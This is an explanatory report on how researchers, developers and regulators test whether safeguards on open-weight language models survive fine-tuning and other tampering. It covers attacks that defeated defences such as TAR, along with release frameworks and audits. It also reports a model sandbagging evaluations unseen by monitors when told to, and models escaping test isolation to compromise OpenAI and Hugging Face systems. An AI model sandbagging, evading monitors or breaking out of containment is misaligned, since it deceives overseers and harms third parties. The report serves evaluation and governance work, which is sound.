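Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models. This result compares only the attacks that were tried. It does not show that the fine-tuning score is an upper limit, which would have to hold for every method in M, including methods nobody has invented. The prompt score and the tampering score are both lower bounds, and a better attack might beat either.

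Luck matters too, because the same attack can fail on one run and succeed on the next. If an attack fails in n independent runs, the highest success rate per run that the failures leave open, with 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 45% after five failures and about 7% after 40. An attacker needs only one success, and at 7% per run, the chance of at least one success in 100 runs is more than 99.9%. Even 40 failures are therefore compatible with an attack that would almost certainly work for someone willing to try it 100 times.

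### Defences that failed when outsiders tested them

The best-known overturned results concern TAR and representation noising. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and described it as the first method to prove robust under its red-teaming. In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which repeated both teams' tests on the models those teams had released. According to this paper, TAR's developers had tried 28 attacks and claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. The developers of representation noising had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

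Small changes to the tests were enough to overturn these findings.

| What changed | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the training examples, over five runs | Representation noising | At two of three learning rates, the most harmful run nearly matched the undefended model |
| Random seed, over five runs | TAR | The best run of each of three attacks passed 60% on the WMDP biology questions; the developers had reported no recovery for two of the attacks and about 45% for the third |
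| Training software | Both | Attacks succeeded more consistently |
| Format of the questions, with no tampering | First release of TAR | Accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% |
| Harmless training data | Both | Much of the suppressed behaviour or knowledge returned |

The reported figures fell within the range of the new runs, so the developers had not misreported anything. The original code for representation noising always presented the examples in the same order, so repeating the test would have produced the same number each time and would not have shown that other orders worked better.

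TAR seemed strong for a different reason. In the attacks that failed, the first few training steps changed the weights so much that they probably broke the model. Qi and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by using a steadier training schedule, so the original test had partly measured how easily a particular attack could go wrong.

The result for question format is more awkward because it involved no attack. The standard WMDP test compares the probabilities of the four answer letters at the start of the reply. In its normal chat format, the first release of TAR tended to answer in sentences, and when people or GPT-4o read them, those sentences showed far more knowledge than the letter probabilities did. A second release fixed this weakness but overreacted to harmless biology questions.

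A team can also hide a weak point by averaging results across attacks. The main results for TAR gave the mean over all 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one fine-tuning method on one dataset. If 27 attacks left a model's score at 25% and one raised it to 65%, the mean would be 26.4%, but an attacker would use the one that worked.

The number of fine-tuning steps also explains some of the disagreement between outside testers. In Che and colleagues' experiment, the best tampering attack raised a TAR model's score to only 36%. Their fine-tuning runs took at most 50 steps, while those of Qi and colleagues took 1,000. The two teams may have tested different versions of TAR, but a reader who had seen only the first result would have thought the defence much stronger than it was. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues claim that TAR resists "hundreds of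 steps" of fine-tuning.

Casper and colleagues write that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best resistance that outside testers have confirmed is around several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues give both figures in steps. The unit matters because each step usually covers many examples. The TAR attacks used 32 or 64 examples per step, so 300 steps would cover between 9,600 and 19,200 examples. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing examples with steps. The gap is clearer for TAR, where both figures are in steps. Its developers claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps, and outsiders defeated it within 1,000.

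### Training for longer

Qi and colleagues varied many details of the attack, while Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, varied mainly its length. They applied six defences to four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes over the same 9,000 harmful examples, taking 3,375 steps, and the researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during the run.

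All 72 runs made the model more harmful, raising its StrongREJECT score by 0.372 on average. With Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference to the final score.

Zloczower and colleagues say this happens because the developer moves first. The developer builds a defence against limited tampering, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack, and then publishes the model. The attacker then decides how much to train and can go past the point the defence allowed for. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment varied only the length of training, so it does not test the explanation directly. Some of the changes counted in "all 72" are also very small, the smallest being 0.022. The researchers built the defended models themselves, in one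 case by adapting a method made for unlearning biology, and that method's developers could object that they would have built a stronger version.

One defence, VAA, did hold on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But before any attack, the defended model's general accuracy was 42.5%, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. If guessing scores about 25%, the defence had removed more than half of the model's ability above guessing. Zloczower and colleagues add that their budget was finite, so they cannot tell whether VAA would have withstood a longer attack.

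Testers need to measure harmfulness throughout tampering because it can peak before the end. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 as general accuracy dropped to 25.5%. An attacker could have saved a copy of the model at the peak, which testers would have missed if they had measured only the final model.

### Searching more widely in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues' toolkit, TamperBench, searches across attack methods as well as their settings. It ran 40 trials for each pairing of nine attacks with 21 open-weight models, or 7,560 in all. Every model, including the five with added defences, became much more harmful under at least one attack that lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, the general test, by no more than 10%.

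Raising the limit on lost ability is a practical example of nesting one search inside a larger one. A limit of 20% admits more modified versions than a limit of 10%, and the change raised the harmfulness scores of several models by double digits. With no limit, the most harmful version of one defended Llama 3 model scored 0% on MMLU-Pro, down from 40%. The limit is also imprecise, because Hossain and colleagues measured general ability with 140 questions. This gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so whether some versions are excluded depends on chance.

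Among the defended models, TAR again had the lowest average harmfulness score across the malicious attacks, at 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended Llama model. But before any tampering, it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the other defended models scored at least 40%. It gave no answer letter in 22% of its replies, but grading the full replies raised its score only to 24%.

Another defence, Triplet, trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless content apart. Hossain and colleagues named it as a leading defence in the February 2026 abstract of their study, but it looked less effective in the later version. Its average score there was 0.70 by one of the two graders, not far below the 0.76 without a defence.

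They also tested a second set of 21 defended models. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, left Llama 3 scoring about 8% on MMLU-Pro before any attack. Guessing would score about 10%, since most of the questions have ten options. Ordinary training on the data used for CTRL did similar damage, so the data or the settings may be at fault rather than the method. A failed attack on such a model provides almost no evidence, because the model could not have helped an attacker anyway.

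Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, try to catch this problem with one number. They measure a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and calculate:

resistance at step t = (1 − accuracy on WMDP biology) × general accuracy

Each model's score combines its values over the whole attack. TAR came last of 11 models, with 0.145, even though its average error rate on the biology questions was about 92%. A model that guessed on four-option questions would be wrong 75% of the time and score 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Since TAR did worse than guessing, it was probably failing to give valid answers.

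One weakness of the measure is that it counts a small model that never learned much biology as resistant, which may be why a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters came second. Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that models deteriorate unevenly and sometimes recover for a while. With 100 questions per test, some of those recoveries may be noise.

### What a test before release cannot include

Published weights stay the same, but the set M of methods an attacker can use on them can only grow. An attacker in 2029 will have every method that exists today, plus any invented by then.

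Some of that growth needs no change to the weights. When OpenAI's team attacked gpt-oss, the model failed many hacking tasks because it managed its time badly and misread its tools. Better agent software could correct much of that, so the low scores from August 2025 partly reflect the software used at the time. Search tools can also supply facts that a developer filtered out of the training data. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the same may apply to models, but they know of no direct test in large models.

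An attacker can also use later models to improve an older one. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that open models can gain dangerous capabilities when fine-tuned on a stronger model's harmless-looking outputs.

The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000-step attack on the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues costs about $200, compared with the $50 that Maiwald and colleagues estimate. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, it assumes that each year hardware gives 1.4 times as much computing per dollar and better training methods cut the computing needed by a factor of 3. Under these assumptions, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year.

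| | Hardware progress only | Hardware and better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost over three years | 2.7-fold | 74-fold |
| Cost needed today to stay above $10,000 for three years | About $27,000 | About $740,000 |

The right-hand column probably overstates how fast fine-tuning gets cheaper, because much of the progress in training methods helps people building new models, and an attacker starting from old weights cannot use all of it. The faster rate is a better guide to another limit described in the essay. Nobody will pay more to break a safeguard than it would cost to train an equivalent model without one, so the falling cost of training caps the value of any defence. According to the essay, AI agents are also likely to take over more of the engineering, which would leave money as the main obstacle.

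A developer may never learn that someone has drawn more capability out of its model than its own test did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that open weights let people build on a model's abilities without oversight. Since developers can add few protections once the weights are public, Tse and colleagues argue that they have to set the margin of safety differently for open-weight models. If a tampered model scores just under a danger threshold, the margin is too small to allow for three years of better tools.

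### When a failure is informative

A failed attack can still support a limited claim about a particular kind of attacker. How strongly it supports that claim depends on how the evaluators ran the test.

Reports that tampering failed to raise a score should state the tampering budget. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it cannot be opened. A comparable claim for a model might be that a team of three specialists, with $50,000 of computing and public data, did not raise the score above 35% in a month. The number of training steps alone is a poor measure of the budget, because the computing each step requires depends on the size of the model and the number of examples in the step.

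The method also has to work on control models with a known hidden ability, such as password-locked ones. Suppose one in five models of a given kind hides a dangerous ability, and the method never finds an ability that is absent. If the method succeeds on 90% of the controls, a failure lowers the chance that the tested model is hiding something from 20% to about 2%. If it succeeds on only 30%, the chance falls to about 15%, and the evaluators have learned very little. This calculation assumes that the method works as well on the tested model as on the controls, which might not be true if the tested model resisted training of its own accord.

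For a defended model, a simpler control is the same model without the defence. Zloczower and colleagues also ran each attack recipe on the undefended version. If a recipe fails there too, its failure on the defended model is not evidence that the defence works.

Independent testers matter because a team that builds a defence tends to test the attacks it had in mind. Independent testers defeated TAR by working out why some attacks had failed and changing them accordingly. Even the impressive 10,000-step result for filtered models needs independent confirmation, since the team that trained the models also ran the attack. Outside testers can miss weaknesses too, especially on a small budget.

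Finally, the score should have levelled off as the testers increased their effort. Zloczower and colleagues take this check from Carlini and colleagues, who advised testers attacking image classifiers and other systems to double the number of attack steps and confirm that success does not increase. Scores of 31%, 32% and 32% after 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps suggest that more of the same training would add little. If the scores were instead still rising, at 31%, 36% and 43%, the testers stopped too early, even if the final score is low.

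A flat curve is convincing only if the model still works, because a broken model also stops improving. It also applies only to the kind of effort the testers increased. Zloczower and colleagues trained for longer on the same 9,000 examples, so a flat curve in their experiment would not show whether an attacker with more varied data could raise the score.

### Gaps in current practice

Few tampering evaluations meet all of these conditions. Casper and colleagues give several reasons in their survey of open problems. Testers report effort in different units, such as tokens, steps or computing power, which makes results hard to compare. Existing toolkits cover only part of what an attacker could do. Most research on tamper resistance has focused on fine-tuning, although people can also merge models, compress them or train them to imitate other models, and any of these may weaken safeguards.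 *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly objects that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than training requires.

Evaluators can't try every combination, and researchers do not yet know which attacks are necessary and which only repeat what another attack has found. Knowing this would help evaluators more than having more methods, because they could use a fixed budget on attacks that fail for different reasons. At present, a test with nine attacks might explore nine weaknesses or the same two or three several times.

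It is also unclear how much resistance to tampering would be useful. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence could outperform every other defence in a benchmark and still delay a real attacker by less than an hour.

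## How tampering results enter company frameworks, laws and audits

Developers must decide whether to release a model before anyone can be sure tampering has revealed everything the model can do. Many large developers now make that decision under a written framework that sets out how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger protections. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, all its member companies have published frameworks that treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

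### From a score to a release decision

The developer first names a threat, such as a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that threat would call for stronger protections. Evaluators test the model and, because their best score is only a lower bound, add an allowance for ability they may have missed. The model counts as dangerous if:

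measured score + allowance ≥ threshold

The developer then judges whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough, and decides whether to release.

In this invented example, the threshold is 60% on a biology test. The version of the model that its developer would release scores 6% because it refuses most of the questions. After fine-tuning, the model scores 54%.

| Step | Open-weight release | Closed release |
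|---|---|---|
| Tampered score | 54% | 54% |
| Allowance | 15 points, because attackers can keep improving their copies for years | 8 points, for better prompts and tools before the next evaluation in six months |
| Figure to compare with 60% | 69% | 62% |
| Safeguards that count | Only those that survive tampering, and the score already reflects them | Refusals, filters, monitoring, account bans and protection against theft |
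| Decision | Withhold the weights | Release if the safeguards are strong enough |

An evaluator who tested only the released versions would have recorded 6% for both models. Both count as dangerous under the tampered score, but only the closed model has protections left to assess. Its developer can count refusals as a protection because users cannot remove them by further training. Users can do this to the open model, so its risk has to be judged by the tampered score, which measures what the model can do without refusals.

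The assessment of the closed model depends on keeping its weights secret, because a thief would be in the same position as someone who had downloaded an open model. It also depends on the 8-point allowance for missed ability. With a 5-point allowance, the closed model would come out at 59% and need no extra protection, and nobody knows how to measure missed ability to within 3 points.

A developer can also correct a mistake in a closed model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the open release of highly cyber-capable models as a "persistent and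 irreversible risk of misuse".

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through the closed version of this process in 2026. In August, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It slowed parts of the model's development because of that doubt, in practice making an allowance for uncertainty, though not one expressed in points. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient, and it released the model two days later. Only a small group of testers initially got access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

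Most of the protections that justified the release work only while OpenAI runs the model. OpenAI can restrict accounts it considers risky, screen requests with classifiers and stop a task that looks unauthorised. The remaining protection is refusal training, which an attacker with the weights could remove cheaply. The same capability finding would therefore have counted against publishing Astra's weights. This problem did not arise with gpt-oss, because OpenAI concluded that even the maliciously fine-tuned version stayed below the lower "High" level.

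### What company frameworks require

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At Critical capability, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends protections. Company leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, then assesses the remaining risk.

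Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, evaluators are to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses the test questions, using the best available tools. If OpenAI will release the weights, they are also to fine-tune the model. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability, but gives no rule for how much to allow for what the round missed. Two careful reviewers could therefore look at the same score and disagree about whether the model had reached the High threshold.

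In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting this framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing Critical threshold.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more explicit about tampering. It required evaluators to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, and therefore to test models without the safety training that might hide an ability. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning, better tools and expert prompting. Including theft is important because it gives the developer of a closed model a reason to test for attackers who have the weights.

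The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. The company runs early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical capability level. It aims to equip the model with supporting software and other "augmentations" so that the tests reflect systems people are likely to build with it. Fine-tuning could be one of these augmentations, but the framework has no separate rule for it or for versions of the model that never refuse requests. The early warning triggers action below the critical level, which provides the margin for abilities the tests miss.

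All three companies therefore accept that the released model's score can be too low, but they leave much more to judgement about how hard evaluators must try to raise it. None sets a minimum tampering budget that would let an outsider interpret a failed attempt.

Company frameworks increasingly cover the stages before release as well as release itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides its protections into stages for research, internal use and public release. A hidden ability can do damage during research, long before the release review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should come before any further reinforcement learning on the company's most advanced models. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework for them. For now,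 a tampering result is one piece of evidence in a broad judgement, and no formal argument shows exactly which conclusion depends on it.

### What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring tampering tests. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, applies to the most advanced models. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation that reduces the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging, and the code lists fine-tuning among the suitable techniques. Their elicitation efforts must at least match those of the attackers in the scenario under study.

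The same chapter requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide how much risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capabilities missed through weak elicitation, later improvements in the model's abilities, and safeguards that attackers get around. The code does not specify how large the margin must be. Signatories must also give independent evaluators access to versions with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. This leaves a gap, because a developer that has never made a helpful-only model has none to share.

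California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, works mainly through disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, which thresholds they use and how they involve outside evaluators. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. The law mentions fine-tuning in defining how much computing makes a model a "frontier" model, but it does not require developers to fine-tune models as a test, evaluate helpful-only versions or account for abilities that tests may have missed. A company whose framework promised only prompt tests could apparently comply by running only those.

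OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers both catastrophic risks under the California law and systemic risks under the EU Act. It applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might evade oversight. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, so the rules that matter most for tampering are still those OpenAI wrote for itself.

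American standards guidance is voluntary. A January 2025 draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, advises developers to consider how malicious actors could modify a model, including by fine-tuning, and to weigh the risk against what existing tools already allow. This advice gives evaluators a reason to tamper with open-weight models, but developers face no penalty for ignoring it.

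### What developers disclose

Developers' published testing falls well short of the EU code's standard. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no results from tampering tests. To their knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only such model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since stated that it tested versions of Inkling with their refusals suppressed, but it published no scores.

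Some developers have disclosed little even about ordinary safety tests. In a mid-2025 review of the public record, Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta said it had evaluated its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but gave no methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 showed that the model rarely complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and breaches of privacy, which are very different from the threats most company frameworks cover. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1. A company may test more than it publishes, but users and regulators who see only the public record cannot take the unpublished tests into account.

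Developers of closed models usually publish more about dangerous capabilities, but they do not always describe the version they tested. OpenAI does not mention a fine-tuned or helpful-only version in its account of how it reached the Critical finding for Astra. The benchmark results come from a configuration with access to Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives approved users more of the model's defensive cybersecurity abilities. That configuration is less restricted than the public one, but readers cannot tell how much ability its remaining restrictions hid.

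The omission matters little for this finding. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws because the model might have seen the original ones in training, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led tests, the model also broke out of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Stronger elicitation could only have added to these successes. The omission would matter much more if OpenAI had concluded that Astra was below the threshold.

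### The December 2026 cyber test

AISI provided further evidence about Astra with a test called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes it as the institute's hardest cyber range, modelled on a company network. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weakness planted for models to find. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed its design. The institute spent five months building it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

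| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results therefore show what an attacker might achieve if the safeguards failed, which is what matters for a capability threshold. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results do not show what the models would do for members of the public.

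The test supported OpenAI's Critical rating, but OpenAI did not publish it as the basis for that rating. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on the evidence of its own benchmarks and experts, three months before AISI released its results. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched the model with a Critical rating a few days later. The two organisations may have discussed the results before the launch, but AISI's public conclusion, as Constantin reports it, is that the results support OpenAI's view of both models.

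That support is limited. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach Critical either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is relevant mainly to the second, and it is a single simulated network with no active defenders. A setup error also gave the models extra starting access. If the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra were independent, they imply with 95% confidence a success rate of at least about 78%, but only on this network and under these conditions.

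Irregular, another outside evaluator, was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI's own experts, however, saw it break into a hardened browser and operating system. The two teams may have used different targets, tools or amounts of effort. When one competent team succeeds and another fails, the success is better evidence of what the model can do, provided that the targets were in fact hardened. The failure still helps in estimating how reliably the model can do it.

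By the same reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's result is the least certain of the three, because its failures could reflect either a lack of ability or elicitation that was too weak. The finding that the two Astra models can break into such a network is therefore more certain than any estimate of how far ahead of Sol they are.

### When the developer removes the safeguards

AISI did not have to strip the safeguards from these models itself. This arrangement saves an outside evaluator time and computing, avoids the damage that a clumsy modification can do, and works for closed models whose weights the evaluator will never have. It also lets the evaluator spend its effort on the test, and Zero Energy required considerable effort.

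The evaluator must trust that the version it receives shows the model's full ability, but even a developer acting in good faith may supply one that doesn't. "Safeguards disabled" can mean that the developer switched off external filters, trained the model not to refuse, or both. A model with its filters off may still refuse some tasks or make only a weak attempt at them. Training a model not to refuse can also make it worse at the task, as it did in the sandbagging game that Taylor and colleagues ran. A developer might also supply an early version and then improve the model before release.

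Removing refusals does not stop a model from sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, when testers pushed it to, GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors, so the result shows that it can sandbag, not that it does so without being told to. Still, an evaluator who finds nothing suspicious in the model's reasoning cannot conclude from this that a low score reflects the model's real ability.

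An evaluator can check a version supplied by the developer by asking what was changed and comparing its general benchmark scores with those of the released model, which would reveal serious damage. It can also ask to fine-tune the supplied version briefly on the task being measured. If the score rises sharply on new questions, the supplied version was not showing everything the released model could do with a little training. Without such a check, a low score is only as reliable as the developer's account of how it made the version, though a high score is still strong evidence of capability.

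### What auditors can check with different access

The amount of tampering an outside auditor can do depends on what the developer allows.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Test the released model together with its filters | Abilities hidden by refusals, shallow unlearning or sandbagging |
| Prompts to a version without safeguards | Measure ability without first defeating refusals | Whether that version shows full ability, and whether it is sandbagging |
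| Fine-tuning through an interface | Train the model on the task being measured | Anything the provider's data screening, settings or budget rules out, and direct changes to activations |
| Full weights | Use every known kind of tampering | Methods outside the auditor's budget, and whether these are the weights the company deploys |

An auditor who can only prompt a model can judge whether the released product resists the attacks the auditor has thought of. The auditor can say little about an open-weight model, because its attackers will have more access than the auditor did. Even for a closed model, prompting results could be badly misleading if the developer relied on shallow unlearning, as they would have been for the rerouted Llama model that Che and colleagues tested.

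A fine-tuning interface closes much of that gap because training is the most reliable remedy for sandbagging that researchers have found. A commercial service rightly rejects dangerous training data, but it may also reject data an auditor needs. Auditors should therefore have an exemption from the screening, a choice of training settings and enough computing power for repeated runs. They would still rely on the company to apply the training as requested.

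Full access to the weights removes most of these restrictions and also lets the auditor add noise, prune the model or change its activations. To use the strongest controls, the auditor would also need things not in the weights, such as the model's earlier versions, details of its training data and the results of the developer's own failed attempts. For example, comparing a model before and after unlearning is a much better test of whether it lost knowledge than studying only the final version.

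Companies have begun to let outsiders work more closely with their systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The programme has a secure on-site environment, a process for resolving disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Those terms matter because OpenAI had to approve what METR published about gpt-oss. But an assessor could examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring thoroughly without trying to find the upper limit of a model's ability in biology or hacking.

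### A low-risk finding that depends on limited ability

METR's October 2026 review of a risk report by Anthropic shows why an auditor might need to test how limited a model's capabilities are. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

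An invented calculation shows what follows when limited ability carries most of the argument. Suppose catastrophe requires that a model is able to cause it, that the model would try, and that safeguards fail to stop it:

risk = chance it is able × chance it would try × chance safeguards fail

If the chance that the model has the ability is 2% and the other two probabilities are 50% each, the risk is 0.5%. If the next model has an 80% chance of having the ability and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 20%, which is 40 times as high. The estimate for the present model would rise just as much if better elicitation showed that evaluators had underestimated it to the same degree. A low-risk finding based on low ability therefore goes out of date quickly, and it is only as reliable as the tests behind the 2%.

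METR examined harm from a misaligned model rather than misuse by people. A developer assessing misuse can ignore the model's preferences and test a copy trained to comply. With misalignment, the main worry is that a model is capable of harm and hides that capability. Training the model on the dangerous task would test for this directly, provided the training did not teach the skill.

Auditing may soon become more common in the United States. According to a Reuters report of December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines implement a voluntary accord that the six companies signed with President Trump in September.

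The auditors will thus be in place a month before the first standards are due. An auditor of internal controls can establish whether a company ran the tests its framework requires, recorded the results honestly and followed its own release procedure. This would be better than trusting the company's account, but the auditor could not tell whether the tests were strong enough to find a hidden ability without also tampering with the model or examining in detail how the company had done so.

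### The costs of testing

A model without safeguards is dangerous to keep. A thief would not have to remove its refusals and would also gain any attack skills that evaluators had trained into it. The model can also do damage without being stolen. During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI's models broke through the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure the full cyber risk, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

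OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation, encryption of stored model versions and monitoring of everything that Astra-class models do internally. Constantin reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. A small evaluation group may be unable to afford such protections. This is a reason to let auditors work on the developer's premises, even though working there makes them more dependent on the developer.

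Readers of published results need to know the methods and budget to judge how much weight to give a failed attempt, but complete instructions would help attackers. As a compromise, Dombrowski and colleagues published their questions about weapons and cyberattacks without the answers. They note that the most direct measure of dangerous help would be a set of realistic, high-risk requests with correct answers written by experts, but that publishing such a set could pose a serious security risk. A developer can similarly publish the kind of attack, the computing used, the number of attempts and the scores, and show the data and settings only to auditors.

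Overestimating and underestimating a model's abilities both cause harm. When a developer overestimates a model, users face unnecessary safeguards or lose access to a useful system. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems. This disruption may be justified for a model that really is at the Critical level, but it would be unnecessary if the tampering test had taught the model the ability that triggered the rating.

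A company that underestimates a model may not have protections in place when they are needed. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI tests its models heavily, and it made this mistake before any release decision.

The cost of each error affects how much doubt a developer should accept. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and D the loss from holding back a safe one. Release has the lower expected cost only if:

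p × H < (1 − p) × D

If H is 50 times D, the developer should release only when p is below about 2%. If it could withdraw a closed version quickly enough to limit the harm to five times D, it could accept any p below about 17%. If a tampering test left a 10% chance of danger, the developer would therefore be justified in releasing the closed version and withholding the weights, even though the evidence about the model is the same in both cases.
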